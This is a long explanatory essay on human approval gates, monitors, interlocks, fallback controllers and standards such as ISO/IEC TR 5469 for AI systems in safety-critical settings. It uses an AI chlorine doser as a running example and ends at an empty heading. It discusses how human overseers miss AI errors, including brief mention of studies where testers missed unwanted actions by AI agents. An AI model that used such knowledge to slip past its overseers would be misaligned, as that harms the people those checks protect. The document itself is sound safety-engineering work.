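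Both analyses measure average performance, which a safety check can lower while preventing the worst errors. They therefore don't imply that a water works should remove its operator. Suppose the operator stops half of the hazardous doses and wrongly refuses 2% of the sound ones, or about 146 a year. The share of correct decisions falls from 99.9% for the doser alone to about 98%, but half as many hazardous doses reach the pump. If a wrong refusal causes a little extra work and a hazardous dose poisons people, the works is better off with the operator.

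Gaube and colleagues allow for this case by treating error detection as a less demanding aim than "synergy", where the person and AI system together outperform either alone. An approver needs only to detect errors. However, the bird and hotel results suggest that even this will be hard for an operator who is much less expert at dosing than the software.

### The Therac-25 and the Patriot

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, used no AI but relied on an operator to confirm its actions. In a Military Times opinion article, the engineer Mikey Dickerson writes that the machine frequently stopped with unclear error messages, and the operator could press P to proceed. The errors were rarely meaningful, so operators became used to restarting the machine, by his account dozens or hundreds of times a day. The Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses,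 and three of them died.

The fullest account of the accidents is the 1993 investigation by Leveson and Turner. In one case in Texas in 1986, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The screen indicated that the patient had received only 6 of the prescribed 202 units of radiation, but the machine had already delivered an enormous overdose. The operator pressed P, as usual, and the machine fired again.

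Habit explains only part of this accident. The screen indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, so continuing would have seemed reasonable even to someone who read it carefully. The operator had no independent measurement of the dose, and could not see or hear the patient because the intercom and video link to the treatment room were not working that day.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One was a British Tornado, shot down on 23 March, and both its crew members were killed. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had taught them little about identifying false alarms. The inquiry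 found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that the crew saw a track of an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. The system could not fire while its launchers were on standby. When an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, the system, which was in automatic mode, fired. Standby had served as an approval step, but the people who ended it did not realise that they were authorising a shot.

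The crew in the Tornado case confirmed a wrong recommendation, while in the F/A-18 case people failed to supervise what the system would do next. A US Defense Science Board review later recommended more operator involvement and control. That would help only if operators also had more time and better information than the crew that fired on the Tornado.

### Why approvers miss errors, and what helps

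**Rare errors.** People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched images for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Hazardous doses at the water works are ten times rarer than that, though checking a dose is a different task from searching an image.

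One remedy is to add test errors to the work and tell people how they did. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, short practice periods with many targets and full feedback kept volunteers' misses down when targets became rare again. The volunteers became more willing to report a target, which also means more false alarms, but no better at telling targets from other objects. The works could mix one fake hazardous proposal a week into the real ones, as long as the gate can never execute it. This would also let the works estimate the miss rate within months, since the about seven real hazardous doses a year are too few to do so.

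Trainers can use the same idea. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* recommends confronting trainees with system errors, and describes the "learned carelessness" that can develop when a system has run for a long time without trouble. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested such training in 2008 under conditions similar to those in a control room. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but the researchers concluded that this might not prevent complacency completely.

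**Habituation.** The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits the account of operators pressing P on the Therac-25. Asking less often did not help in Yan's experiment, where one group set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the group asked to approve every action.

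The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most unwanted actions still came to them for approval, and they approved most of those. Yan's rules sorted actions by type, so a prompt about spending money could concern a purchase the user wanted or one that nobody had requested. A rule that requires operator approval only for doses above 2.0 milligrams per litre sorts by danger, which may work better, though Yan did not test that kind of rule.

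The wording of an approval prompt may matter as much as the number of prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared a log with a screen that organized the same evidence by the pending action's consequences. People using the screen approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster, although the difference in approvals was uncertain because the sample was small.

An operator who stops working out doses gradually loses the ability to judge them. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods.

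Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand sometimes to keep up their skills. The Straits Times presents this as a lesson from earlier accidents but doesn't report any measurement of its effect. The works could have each operator set doses without the doser for one shift a month and compare the results over time to check whether operators are keeping their skills.

**Time pressure.** The Tornado case shows the harm that can follow when people have only a minute to decide. Management can also create time pressure through productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, as Gaube and colleagues point out. If the works judged its operators by how fast they cleared the queue, it would be rewarding them for not checking. The natural remedies are to remove such targets and allow more time for each decision, but none of the experiments above measured the effect of extra time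 by itself.

**Dependence on the same data.** Neither the Therac-25's operator nor the Tornado battery's crew had a reliable independent source that contradicted the machine. A second chlorine sensor would give the water works operator an independent reading. But the students in the 1999 flight experiment had accurate instruments and still followed most of the wrong instructions. To keep the operator from ignoring the second reading, the gate could require them to type it in before approving.

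In a 2000 study of student crews, Skitka and colleagues tested two other ways to get people to cross-check. Training about automation bias reduced how many wrong instructions people followed, but not how many events they missed when the aid was silent. Adding a second crew member reduced neither. Two people at the same screen may each assume the other has checked, which is another reason to give a second approver a separate task.

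An operator who sees an AI system's proposed dose of 3.0 before forming a judgement may look for reasons why 3.0 is right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* suggests having the person reach a judgement before the system's output appears. Fogliato and colleagues tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

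At the works, this method would probably stop more of both the hazardous and the sound doses. That may be worthwhile for the two large doses a day, where the operator could write down an expected dose before opening the proposal, but it would not be for routine changes of 0.1.

### Who takes the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that the human operator of a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails. Operators are sometimes put in this position intentionally. The designers and managers may then escape scrutiny, leaving the fault that caused the accident in place.

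An authorisation gate makes it easy to blame the operator. After an overdose, the log contains the digital signature of the operator who approved it. The log may not record the manager's decision to put one person in charge of two control rooms, or the engineer's decision to connect the screen and the doser to the same faulty sensor. The operator approved the dose but might not have been able to tell that anything was wrong.

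The reply to Elish is that people check more carefully when they know they must answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students in the simulated flight task. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, both of which they could improve by checking, made fewer errors of automation bias. The students did not face dismissal or prosecution, which might affect a working operator differently.

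*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* says that accountability may make people more attentive, but that someone who has to justify every override in a report may stop overriding. The works could reduce this imbalance by asking operators for a short reason whenever they approve or refuse a large dose.

The same paper argues that the power, knowledge and self-control needed for effective oversight also make a person morally responsible for preventing a harm. By this standard, if the screen showed two sensors in disagreement and the operator approved the dose without looking, the works can fairly hold the operator responsible. If the sensors agreed but both took their readings from the same blocked pipe, whoever designed or accepted that arrangement is responsible.

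## What protects people when an approval is wrong?

If the operator approves a dangerous dose, technical safeguards can still keep it from harming anyone. The pump may be too small to deliver the dose, an interlock may block it, a simpler controller may take over from the AI system, or the trip may shut off the pump. These safeguards work the same way whether a person or the AI system chose the dose. But they can fail together, because one blocked pipe or dirty lens can give several of them false readings.

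### Limits, interlocks and trips

A hard output limit is built into the equipment, so no command can exceed it. The water works could install a pump that cannot exceed the harmless dose of 2.0 milligrams per litre. But in a storm the works may need 3.0 or more, so it would need a second pump for storms.

The storm pump needs an interlock, a device that prevents an action unless a particular condition holds. It could keep the pump's power off unless a separate meter detects muddy water. A second interlock could cut power to both pumps whenever the water stops flowing. Otherwise, a pump could keep adding chlorine to still water, and the first customers to receive that water would get a concentrated dose.

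Limiting the supply of chlorine helps less, because a tank refilled daily could still hold enough to overdose a town. The works treats 10 cubic metres of water a minute and, at a dose of 1.0 milligram per litre, uses 14.4 kilograms of chlorine a day, so it could feed the pumps from a 20-kilogram tank. At 5.0 milligrams per litre, a full tank would still last six hours and 40 minutes.

The Therac-25, the radiation machine whose operators got used to pressing P, shows why interlocks matter. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, but the manufacturer left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Leveson and Turner report that a related software error later turned up in the Therac-20, where it blew fuses but overdosed nobody.

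A trip responds to the condition of the plant, whatever the command. The works' trip measures chlorine in the treatment tank, and engineers have to set the trip point below the level they want to avoid because chlorine can keep rising after it is reached. Suppose the level can rise by at worst 0.4 milligrams per litre a minute, the sensor takes a minute to respond and the pump takes half a minute to stop. The level could then rise by another 0.6 milligrams per litre after reaching the trip point, so a trip meant to keep it below 2.0 has to be set at 1.4.

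The normal level is about 1.0, so a trip at 1.4 will sometimes shut the pump needlessly, and staff may be tempted to disconnect the trip. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, describes a case in which an independent safeguard was missing. On 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built automatic braking into the car, but Uber had disabled it in favour of its own system. Uber's system kept changing its classification of the woman and did not brake until a fraction of a second before the collision.

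### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report on functional safety that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged, classifies AI on two scales. The usage level describes what the AI does in relation to a safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | An AI model in the trip decides when to shut the pump |
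| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | An AI model in the trip reports that its sensor is drifting |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety function that can make automated decisions | Engineers use AI to write the trip's software |
| B2 | Used only to develop a safety function that cannot make automated decisions | Engineers use AI to design an alarm that asks the operator to stop the pump |
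| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The doser proposes overdoses that the trip has to stop |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of separation and control of the AI's behaviour | An AI model forecasts chemical bills on an office computer that cannot reach the plant |

The technology class describes whether engineers can show that the AI has the properties safety requires. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. A simple formula with hand-chosen coefficients would often qualify. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, they know of no such methods. One product can span several classes. For example, the software libraries underneath a neural network may be Class I, while the trained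 network is Class II or III.

The level and class together determine what engineers can do:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Apply existing functional safety concepts | Apply those concepts plus additional requirements | No sufficient set of methods known in 2024 |
| D | Apply existing concepts | Apply existing concepts | Apply existing concepts |

The table also restricts the AI's learning to development at levels A1 to C, but allows it to continue in operation at level D. If the works retrains its doser every week, it should therefore do so on a separate computer and check the new version before installing it.

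TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a Class III doser at level C would not violate it, but the owner would have no recognised way to argue that the doser was safe enough. Ladkin points out that courts and other outside organisations treat even purely informative documents like this as a guide to good professional practice. Some other international standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions, according to TR 5469.

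### Classifying the doser

With the authorisation gate in place, the doser is at level C because its errors put demands on the trip. If the works removes the gate and lets the doser change the dose automatically, the number of overdoses the trip has to stop changes, but the doser stays at level C because the distinction between automated and other decisions applies only at levels A and B.

A manager at the works could change the doser's level without modifying the AI system, for example by removing the valve that closes the outlet when chlorine runs low and relying on the doser to keep the water disinfected. The doser would then be performing a safety function, which would put it at A1 if it acts automatically and arguably at A2 if the operator makes every decision.

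Moving the doser to level D would require a barrier that keeps doses harmless whatever the doser proposes. The works would have to show that the barrier was reliable, but it could build the barrier from ordinary logic and use existing standards. This may be the best option if the doser is a large neural network that nobody can move out of Class III.

TR 5469 accepts a human supervisor who acknowledges a system's decisions, but warns that this sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road cannot see why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over. An operator at the works could likewise override the doser's cautious dose and choose an overdose, so the trip must also be able to stop doses chosen by the operator.

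### Switching to a simpler controller

Clause 10 of TR 5469 prefers a system that can tolerate an AI failure to one that relies only on better AI. Clause 10.2 describes three designs, which engineers can use separately or together:

- A monitor detects when the AI may be unsafe and switches to a back-up that does not use AI.
- A supervision function restricts the AI to a safe set of actions.
- Several AI models work on the same problem and the system combines their outputs, for example by voting.

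The back-up does not have to perform as well as the AI. At the works, it could set the chlorine feed by multiplying the water flow by a fixed dose, with a small correction from the outlet sensor. It would respond slowly to storms and waste some chlorine on clear days, but engineers could test it across the full range of flows and sensor readings. The computer scientist Lui Sha described a well-known version of this arrangement, called Simplex, in 2001.

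Knowing when to switch is harder. A monitor can check the AI's inputs for conditions that were absent from its training data, where nobody has verified its behaviour. Simple limits on each input are unlikely to find every gap. The doser's training data may include many examples of muddy water and of near-freezing water but none of both together. If both then occur at once, each reading would pass its own limit. Statistical methods exist for detecting unusual combinations, but very small disturbances can also cause errors in a neural network, and these are difficult to detect from the inputs.

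A monitor that checks the AI's output doesn't need to know why the AI went wrong. It can compare each dose with a limit or with a second model's dose. At the works, an alarm could sound when the doser and the simple rule differ by more than 0.5 milligrams per litre. In a storm, the doser may well be right and the rule wrong, so the works would have to decide whether an unnecessary switch is worse than a missed fault.

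A third possible signal is the AI's own confidence score. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often "fail silently", giving wrong answers with high confidence, so engineers have to calibrate the score against actual results before they use it. A 95% score is useful to a monitor only if about 95% of the outputs with that score are correct, and that can stop being true when the river changes.

The monitor can use machine learning, but then engineers have to justify its independence. Suppose the works trains a second model on the doser's past outputs to predict when the doser will be wrong. If the record includes no floods, both models may be unreliable in the first flood.

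The monitor also has to switch early enough for the back-up to reach a safe state. If the tank is already at 1.9 and rising fast, even a perfect back-up may not keep it below 2.0. Once the danger has passed, it would be better for the operator to approve the return to the AI system than for the monitor to switch back automatically. Otherwise the monitor could switch control back and forth repeatedly when a reading hovers around the threshold.

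### Keeping the doser within safe limits

A supervision function leaves the AI in charge but restricts what it can do. TR 5469 notes that engineers sometimes call this a safety cage. The limit is hard to set. The gate's limit of 5.0 suits a bad storm, but a dose of 5.0 is dangerous in clear water. A fixed limit of 2.0 would be safe all year but would make the doser useless in the storms the works bought it for. A very tight limit also removes the benefit of using AI, because the limit ends up determining the dose instead of the AI.

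One solution is to let the limit depend on conditions. Suppose the chlorine level x in the tank follows

dx/dt = a(D − m − x),

where D is the dose, m is the amount of chlorine that the mud uses up and a is the rate at which new water replaces the old. To keep x below 2.0, engineers can require the level to rise more slowly as it approaches 2.0:

dx/dt ≤ c(2.0 − x).

Combining the two gives the highest dose that the supervision function should allow:

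D ≤ m + x + (c/a)(2.0 − x).

If c is twice a, the limits work out as follows:

| Water | Chlorine level now | Highest dose allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear (m = 0) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Clear (m = 0) | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Clear (m = 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Muddy (m = 2.0) | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The doser can give a large dose while the level is low, but has to reduce it as the level rises. Control engineers call this kind of limit a barrier function. If the model and the readings are correct and the pump responds immediately, a level that starts below 2.0 cannot rise above it. TR 5469 says that such limits are usually conservative and do not actively bring a system back towards safety. It therefore suggests using them to trigger a switch to a conventional controller.

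The guarantee depends on m. If dirt on the lens of the cloudiness meter makes clear water look muddy, the supervision function will allow a dose of 5.0 in clear water. If the doser uses the same meter, it may propose that dose. The trip can still catch the error because it measures the chlorine directly.

### How much risk remains?

The works' figures show how much the operator and the trip achieve together. The doser makes 7,300 proposals a year, of which 7.3 are hazardous. Suppose the operator misses 30% of those, which is better than testers did in either of the studies of AI agents with planted or unwanted actions. Then 2.19 hazardous doses a year reach the pump. If the trip fails 1 time in 100,

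7.3 × 0.30 × 0.01 ≈ 0.022 harmful events a year,

or one in 46 years on average. The first could still come early. If events are random, the chance of at least one in the first ten years is about 20%.

The multiplication assumes that the trip is just as likely to work on the doses the operator misses as on any others. Now suppose that the trip's sensor and the doser's sensor, although separate instruments, take their water through the same narrow pipe. In 10% of the cases that get past the operator, the pipe is blocked and the trip cannot detect the overdose. In the other 90%, it fails 1 time in 100 as before:

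2.19 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.24 harmful events a year.

That is one in about four years, or 11 times the earlier rate. Other arrangements give these results:

| Arrangement | Harmful events a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and independent trip | 0.022 | 46 years |
| Operator and trip, shared fault in 10% of cases | 0.24 | 4 years |
| The same, with a trip that otherwise fails only 1 time in 1,000 | 0.22 | 4.5 years |
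| Operator and original trip, shared fault in 1% of cases | 0.044 | 23 years |
| Automatic dosing and independent trip | 0.073 | 14 years |
| Automatic dosing and trip, shared fault in 10% of cases | 0.80 | 15 months |

Making the trip ten times more reliable barely helps while the sensors share a pipe. A second pipe would help far more and probably cost less. On these figures, automatic dosing with an independent trip is also safer than human approval with a trip that shares a fault in 10% of cases, but human approval is safer if that figure is only 1%.

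The shared fault could be worse than this calculation shows. If the blocked pipe makes the chlorine look low, the false reading may lead the doser to propose the overdose and the operator to approve it, and also prevent the trip from acting. If 10% of hazardous proposals arise this way and pass every safeguard, they alone would cause 0.73 harmful events a year. The remaining proposals would bring the expected total to about 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months.

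Adding more of the same equipment does not solve the problem. Three sensors that vote two to one protect well against one broken sensor, but not against a blocked pipe that feeds all three. For redundant AI models, TR 5469 recommends diversity as well as redundancy, such as different teams, training data, sensing methods and hardware. The works could likewise give the trip its own pipe and power supply, and have it measure chlorine by a different chemical method from the doser. Different technicians should also calibrate the two sensors, since one person with a bad test solution could miscalibrate both.

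The number of overdoses also affects how engineers specify the trip. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, uses the probability of failure on demand for safety functions that have to act no more than once a year. The works' trip would have to act 2.19 times a year, so engineers would have to specify it by its rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. The doser's error rate and the operator's alertness therefore affect the engineering case for the trip, although neither is part of the trip itself.

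### When there is no safe state

TR 5469 lists shutting off the power as one back-up action. This stops a chlorine overdose, but an aircraft in flight or a patient who cannot breathe unaided needs a back-up that keeps working.

Suppose an AI system adjusts a patient's ventilator. If the AI fails, the ventilator could return to a breathing rate and volume that a doctor has set and sound an alarm so that staff can take over, usually with a hand-operated bag nearby. The fixed setting may suit the patient poorly after an hour, but it only has to last until somebody arrives. If the back-up fails once in 10,000 hours of use, the chance of a failure is 1 in 20,000 during a half-hour wait and 1 in 1,000 during a ten-hour wait. Staffing is therefore part of the ventilator's safety design, and a back-up that is adequate in intensive care may be inadequate in a patient's home.

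Pilots who take over from automation may have little time to understand what has happened. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. All three probes were the same type. When their readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. The crew lost control and all 228 people on board died. The automation had detected the fault and handed over control as designed, but the handover did not put the aircraft in a safe state.

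A back-up can also use different equipment to do the same job. In 1989, United Airlines Flight 232 lost the use of all its aerodynamic controls. The crew steered by varying the thrust of the engines, which did not depend on the failed equipment, until the aircraft crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. NASA then developed software that let pilots use their normal controls while the aircraft steered by engine thrust alone. An MD-11 airliner landed using this software in August 1995.

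In the early 2000s, NASA went further with a modified F-15 fighter. Ladkin describes how a neural network helped to keep the aircraft responding normally to the pilot after it lost some of its control surfaces. The usual simple back-up controller may rely on the missing surfaces, so the AI may have a better chance of keeping the aircraft in the air. Engineers then have to show that the AI itself is safe enough. According to a 2010 account that Ladkin quotes, NASA's specialists did this mainly with large numbers of randomised simulations.

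### Criticism of TR 5469

Ladkin, writing in the Safety-Critical Systems eJournal, uses these aircraft to argue that TR 5469 describes AI too narrowly. The passages he quotes describe AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that queries it, for example to make a prediction. He calls such a model an oracle. The algorithm resembles an ordinary software library, which engineers can check under existing standards.

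He argues that an adaptive flight controller does not fit this description because it sends commands to the aircraft instead of answering queries. It also contains the learned knowledge itself, and a wrong command can cause a crash, so nobody could check it as if it were a software library. He concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the safety of adaptive controllers. He also objects that it leaves "algorithm" and "model" undefined.

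Some of this criticism seems to concern a draft. The published TR 5469 defines an AI model, and the corresponding passage describes a model and its parameters, not an algorithm and a model. It compares only a model without its parameters to a software library. That comparison is much easier to defend, because a neural network without its trained parameters contains almost no knowledge of flying. The objection about predictions is also weaker than it looks, because ISO/IEC 22989 uses "prediction" broadly enough to include a command, and Ladkin acknowledges that the text he quotes gives prediction as only one example of an output.

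His conclusion still holds for controllers that learn while operating. TR 5469's table allows learning in operation only at level D, where the AI cannot affect a safety function. A network that adapts in flight to keep a damaged aircraft under control clearly does not belong at that level. The drafters do not appear to have published a reply. Ladkin's doubts were not new. In a mailing-list post, *Observations on ML subsystems of safety-related systems*, Ladkin (2022) recalled that he had not been convinced that many of the drafters understood machine learning, and that he had written a note about it in April 2021.

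Ladkin proposes asking whether a model is accurate, meaning its answers agree with the real world, and whether it is traceable, meaning it can produce a chain of reasoning that justifies them. A controller has to be accurate for every input within its operating envelope, while a model that just answers queries has to be accurate only for those the rest of the system makes. The distinction is useful for the works because testing a doser on every kind of river water is a much larger job than testing a model that only answers whether one sensor is faulty.

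### ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are developing a successor in three parts, the technical specification TS 22440. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to the proposal's rationale, published by BSI, the general functional safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt.

*Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, lists three subjects: AI within a safety function, non-AI safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The works' trip is an example of the second. Engineers are to use Part 1 alongside existing functional safety standards.

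ISO and IEC registered *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* as a project on 6 May 2024. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 ended in April 2026. The consultancy Reynolds & Moore, in *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026), still described the series as a draft when it advertised a webinar for 30 June 2026, and warned that the content could change. A supplier who claimed then that a doser complied with TS 22440 could only have meant a draft.

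The drafting group also has to allow for AI becoming the safer choice in some protective systems. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, raised this shortly before the group met in Sydney, in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025). He expected that anyone who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk, but thought that engineers might one day have to explain why they had not used AI that would have prevented an accident. This may happen sooner for detecting a person in front of a machine, which is difficult with simple logic, than for detecting chlorine, which an ordinary sensor can measure directly.

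## When is waiting for approval more dangerous than acting?

Waiting for approval is more dangerous than acting when harm can occur before a person answers and a needless action would do little damage. Engineers can use a time test to check whether harm can occur before the answer, and a harm test to compare the harm from waiting with the damage from a needless action.

Suppose the AI system at the waterworks also monitors the gas detectors in the chlorine storage room. When it recognises a leak, it can propose closing the valve on the chlorine tank. If closing the valve needs the operator's approval, gas keeps escaping until the operator answers.

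### The time test

Once a hazard is under way, an approver faces the same deadline as a supervisor, so approval is workable only if

detection time + human response time + actuation time < process safety time.

Actuation time is how long the equipment takes to carry out the command. Suppose gas from a cracked pipe would reach people in the yard after five minutes. If the detectors and the AI system take one minute to recognise the leak and the valve takes half a minute to close, the operator has three and a half minutes to decide.

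In ten drills, the operators take 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 10 minutes to respond. The 4-minute and 10-minute responses are too late, but an engineer who used the three-minute average would still conclude that approval works. The test has to use a slow response time, such as one that only 1 response in 100 exceeds, and estimating that takes far more than ten drills.

The starting point of the clock also matters. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, starts it at the failure and adds that a safety system should respond fast enough even under worst-case conditions. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, start it at the alarm:

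process safety time = (value at which harm occurs − alarm setting) ÷ rate of change.

Detection has already happened by then, so an engineer who uses this formula should leave detection time out of the test, but anyone who measures time from the failure has to include it.

Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in a chemical plant's distillation column and the equipment around it: an overheating compressor, rising pressure and a falling liquid level. They compared the results with an EEMUA guideline that allows an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. All three faults would have caused harm well before then, so they concluded that an alarm with an operator's response could not count as a layer of protection. The five minutes available during the water works leak would also fall short of the guideline.

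An automatic safety function also needs a margin. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) cites a rule of thumb that the function should respond in less than half the process safety time. If the works applied this rule to its operators, they would have less than one minute to answer, and they were not that fast in any of the ten drills.

Setting an alarm to trigger earlier gives the operator more time but usually causes more false alarms. It also helps only if the alarm works. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a level sensor failed, so no alarm sounded when a tank was overfilling. An independent switch that should have stopped the flow also failed, and the tank overflowed, causing an explosion.

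### The harm test

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing the expected costs of their errors. Their method needs the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the costs and benefits of each outcome, and the probability of a failure in the first place. A simpler version assumes that automatic action always prevents the harm. It uses five quantities:

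- p, the chance that the alarm is true
- q, the chance that the person answers too late
- H, the harm if nobody acts in time
- C, the cost of a needless action
- f, the chance that the person approves a false alarm

If the works waits for approval, it suffers the harm whenever a true alarm gets a late answer, and it pays for a needless closure whenever the operator approves a false alarm. The expected loss per alarm is pqH + (1 − p)fC. If the valve closes automatically, the works pays for every false alarm but suffers no harm from leaks, so the expected loss is (1 − p)C. Automatic action is therefore better when

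p × q × H > (1 − p) × (1 − f) × C.

Suppose one leak alarm in five is true (p = 0.2), H is 1,000 and C is 20 on the same scale, and the operator approves a quarter of false alarms (f = 0.25). The right side is then 12. If the operator is late half the time, the left side is 100, so the valve should close by itself. If the operator is late only 1 time in 100, the left side is 2, so the works should wait for the operator.

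| Chance of a late answer (q) | Expected loss if the valve waits | Expected loss if it closes automatically |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 104 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 44 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.06 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 16 |

The two choices are equal when the operator is late 6% of the time. In the drills, the operator was late 20% of the time, although the average response passed the time test. According to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action 1 time in 10. That figure includes wrong answers as well as late ones. Both matter here, because an operator who promptly dismisses a real leak does as much harm as one who answers too late. Even at this lower failure rate, the valve should close automatically, because 10% is still above 6%.

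A site could claim that its operators do better than that, but it would need evidence. If it relies on an alarm and the operator's response to cut a major accident risk by a factor of more than ten, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the alarm and operator together as a safety instrumented system. The site then has to follow the functional safety standard that covers automatic trips in the process industries.

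The answer also depends on how often the alarm is right. If only 1 alarm in 50 were true, the left side would fall to 10 even if the operator were late half the time, and the right side would rise to about 15. The works should then wait for approval or, better, buy more reliable detectors. If the valve sometimes sticks, the left side must be multiplied by the chance that it closes, because neither the operator nor the AI system can stop the leak with a stuck valve.

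### Fighter aircraft that pull up by themselves

The case for acting without approval is clearest when a pilot cannot respond. The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out from the forces of hard manoeuvres over Nevada, about six months apart. The system recovered both aircraft. Neither pilot could have answered a request for approval, so both would have died if the system had waited for one.

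Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin, which makes the automatic ground collision avoidance system, credits it in *Auto GCAS* with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes in the F-16. That figure deserves more caution than the count of aircraft saved, because the laboratory helped to develop the system.

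The harm test must also count needless pull-ups, which could spoil an attack or put the aircraft in the path of another one. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command therefore lists, as one of the design rules, that the system should activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. Waiting until the last moment raises p, because a pilot who is awake will usually have pulled up by then, but it also leaves no time to ask anyone for approval. The pilot can still override the system, as Defence Blog notes, so human authority remains in the form of a veto.

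Auto GCAS combines satellite positioning with a digital map of the terrain. Comparing a predicted flight path with a stored map does not require machine learning, and the system in service appears not to use it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one series of flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries.

### Emergency braking in cars and lorries

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs 12 metres to stop if it brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. If another car has stopped 20 metres ahead, it has less than 0.6 seconds to start braking. A driver who takes one second to react will still hit the other car at about 35 kilometres an hour, so asking the driver for permission to brake would be useless.

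Automatic emergency braking usually gives the driver a chance to respond first. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012) defines a collision warning phase that directly precedes the emergency braking phase, and in the braking phase the system demands a deceleration of at least 4 metres per second squared. If the driver does nothing, the brakes come on, just as any supervised system acts unless a person intervenes.

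Cars that brake automatically after warning the driver hit the vehicle ahead less often than cars that only give a warning. In a 2017 study of US police reports, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with only a warning had 27% fewer of these crashes than similar cars without one. For cars that also braked automatically, the reduction was 50%. Buyers of these options may drive more carefully than others, but that would affect both figures. A 2025 study by a partnership of carmakers and the US government found that automatic braking reduced such crashes by 46% in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those of 2021 to 2023.

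Many current cars use machine learning for automatic braking, mainly to recognise vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. Older systems that rely on radar alone can work without it. Both kinds of system can use a simple calculation from distance and closing speed to decide when to brake, but the decision will be wrong if the software has mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian.

### Handing a car back to its driver

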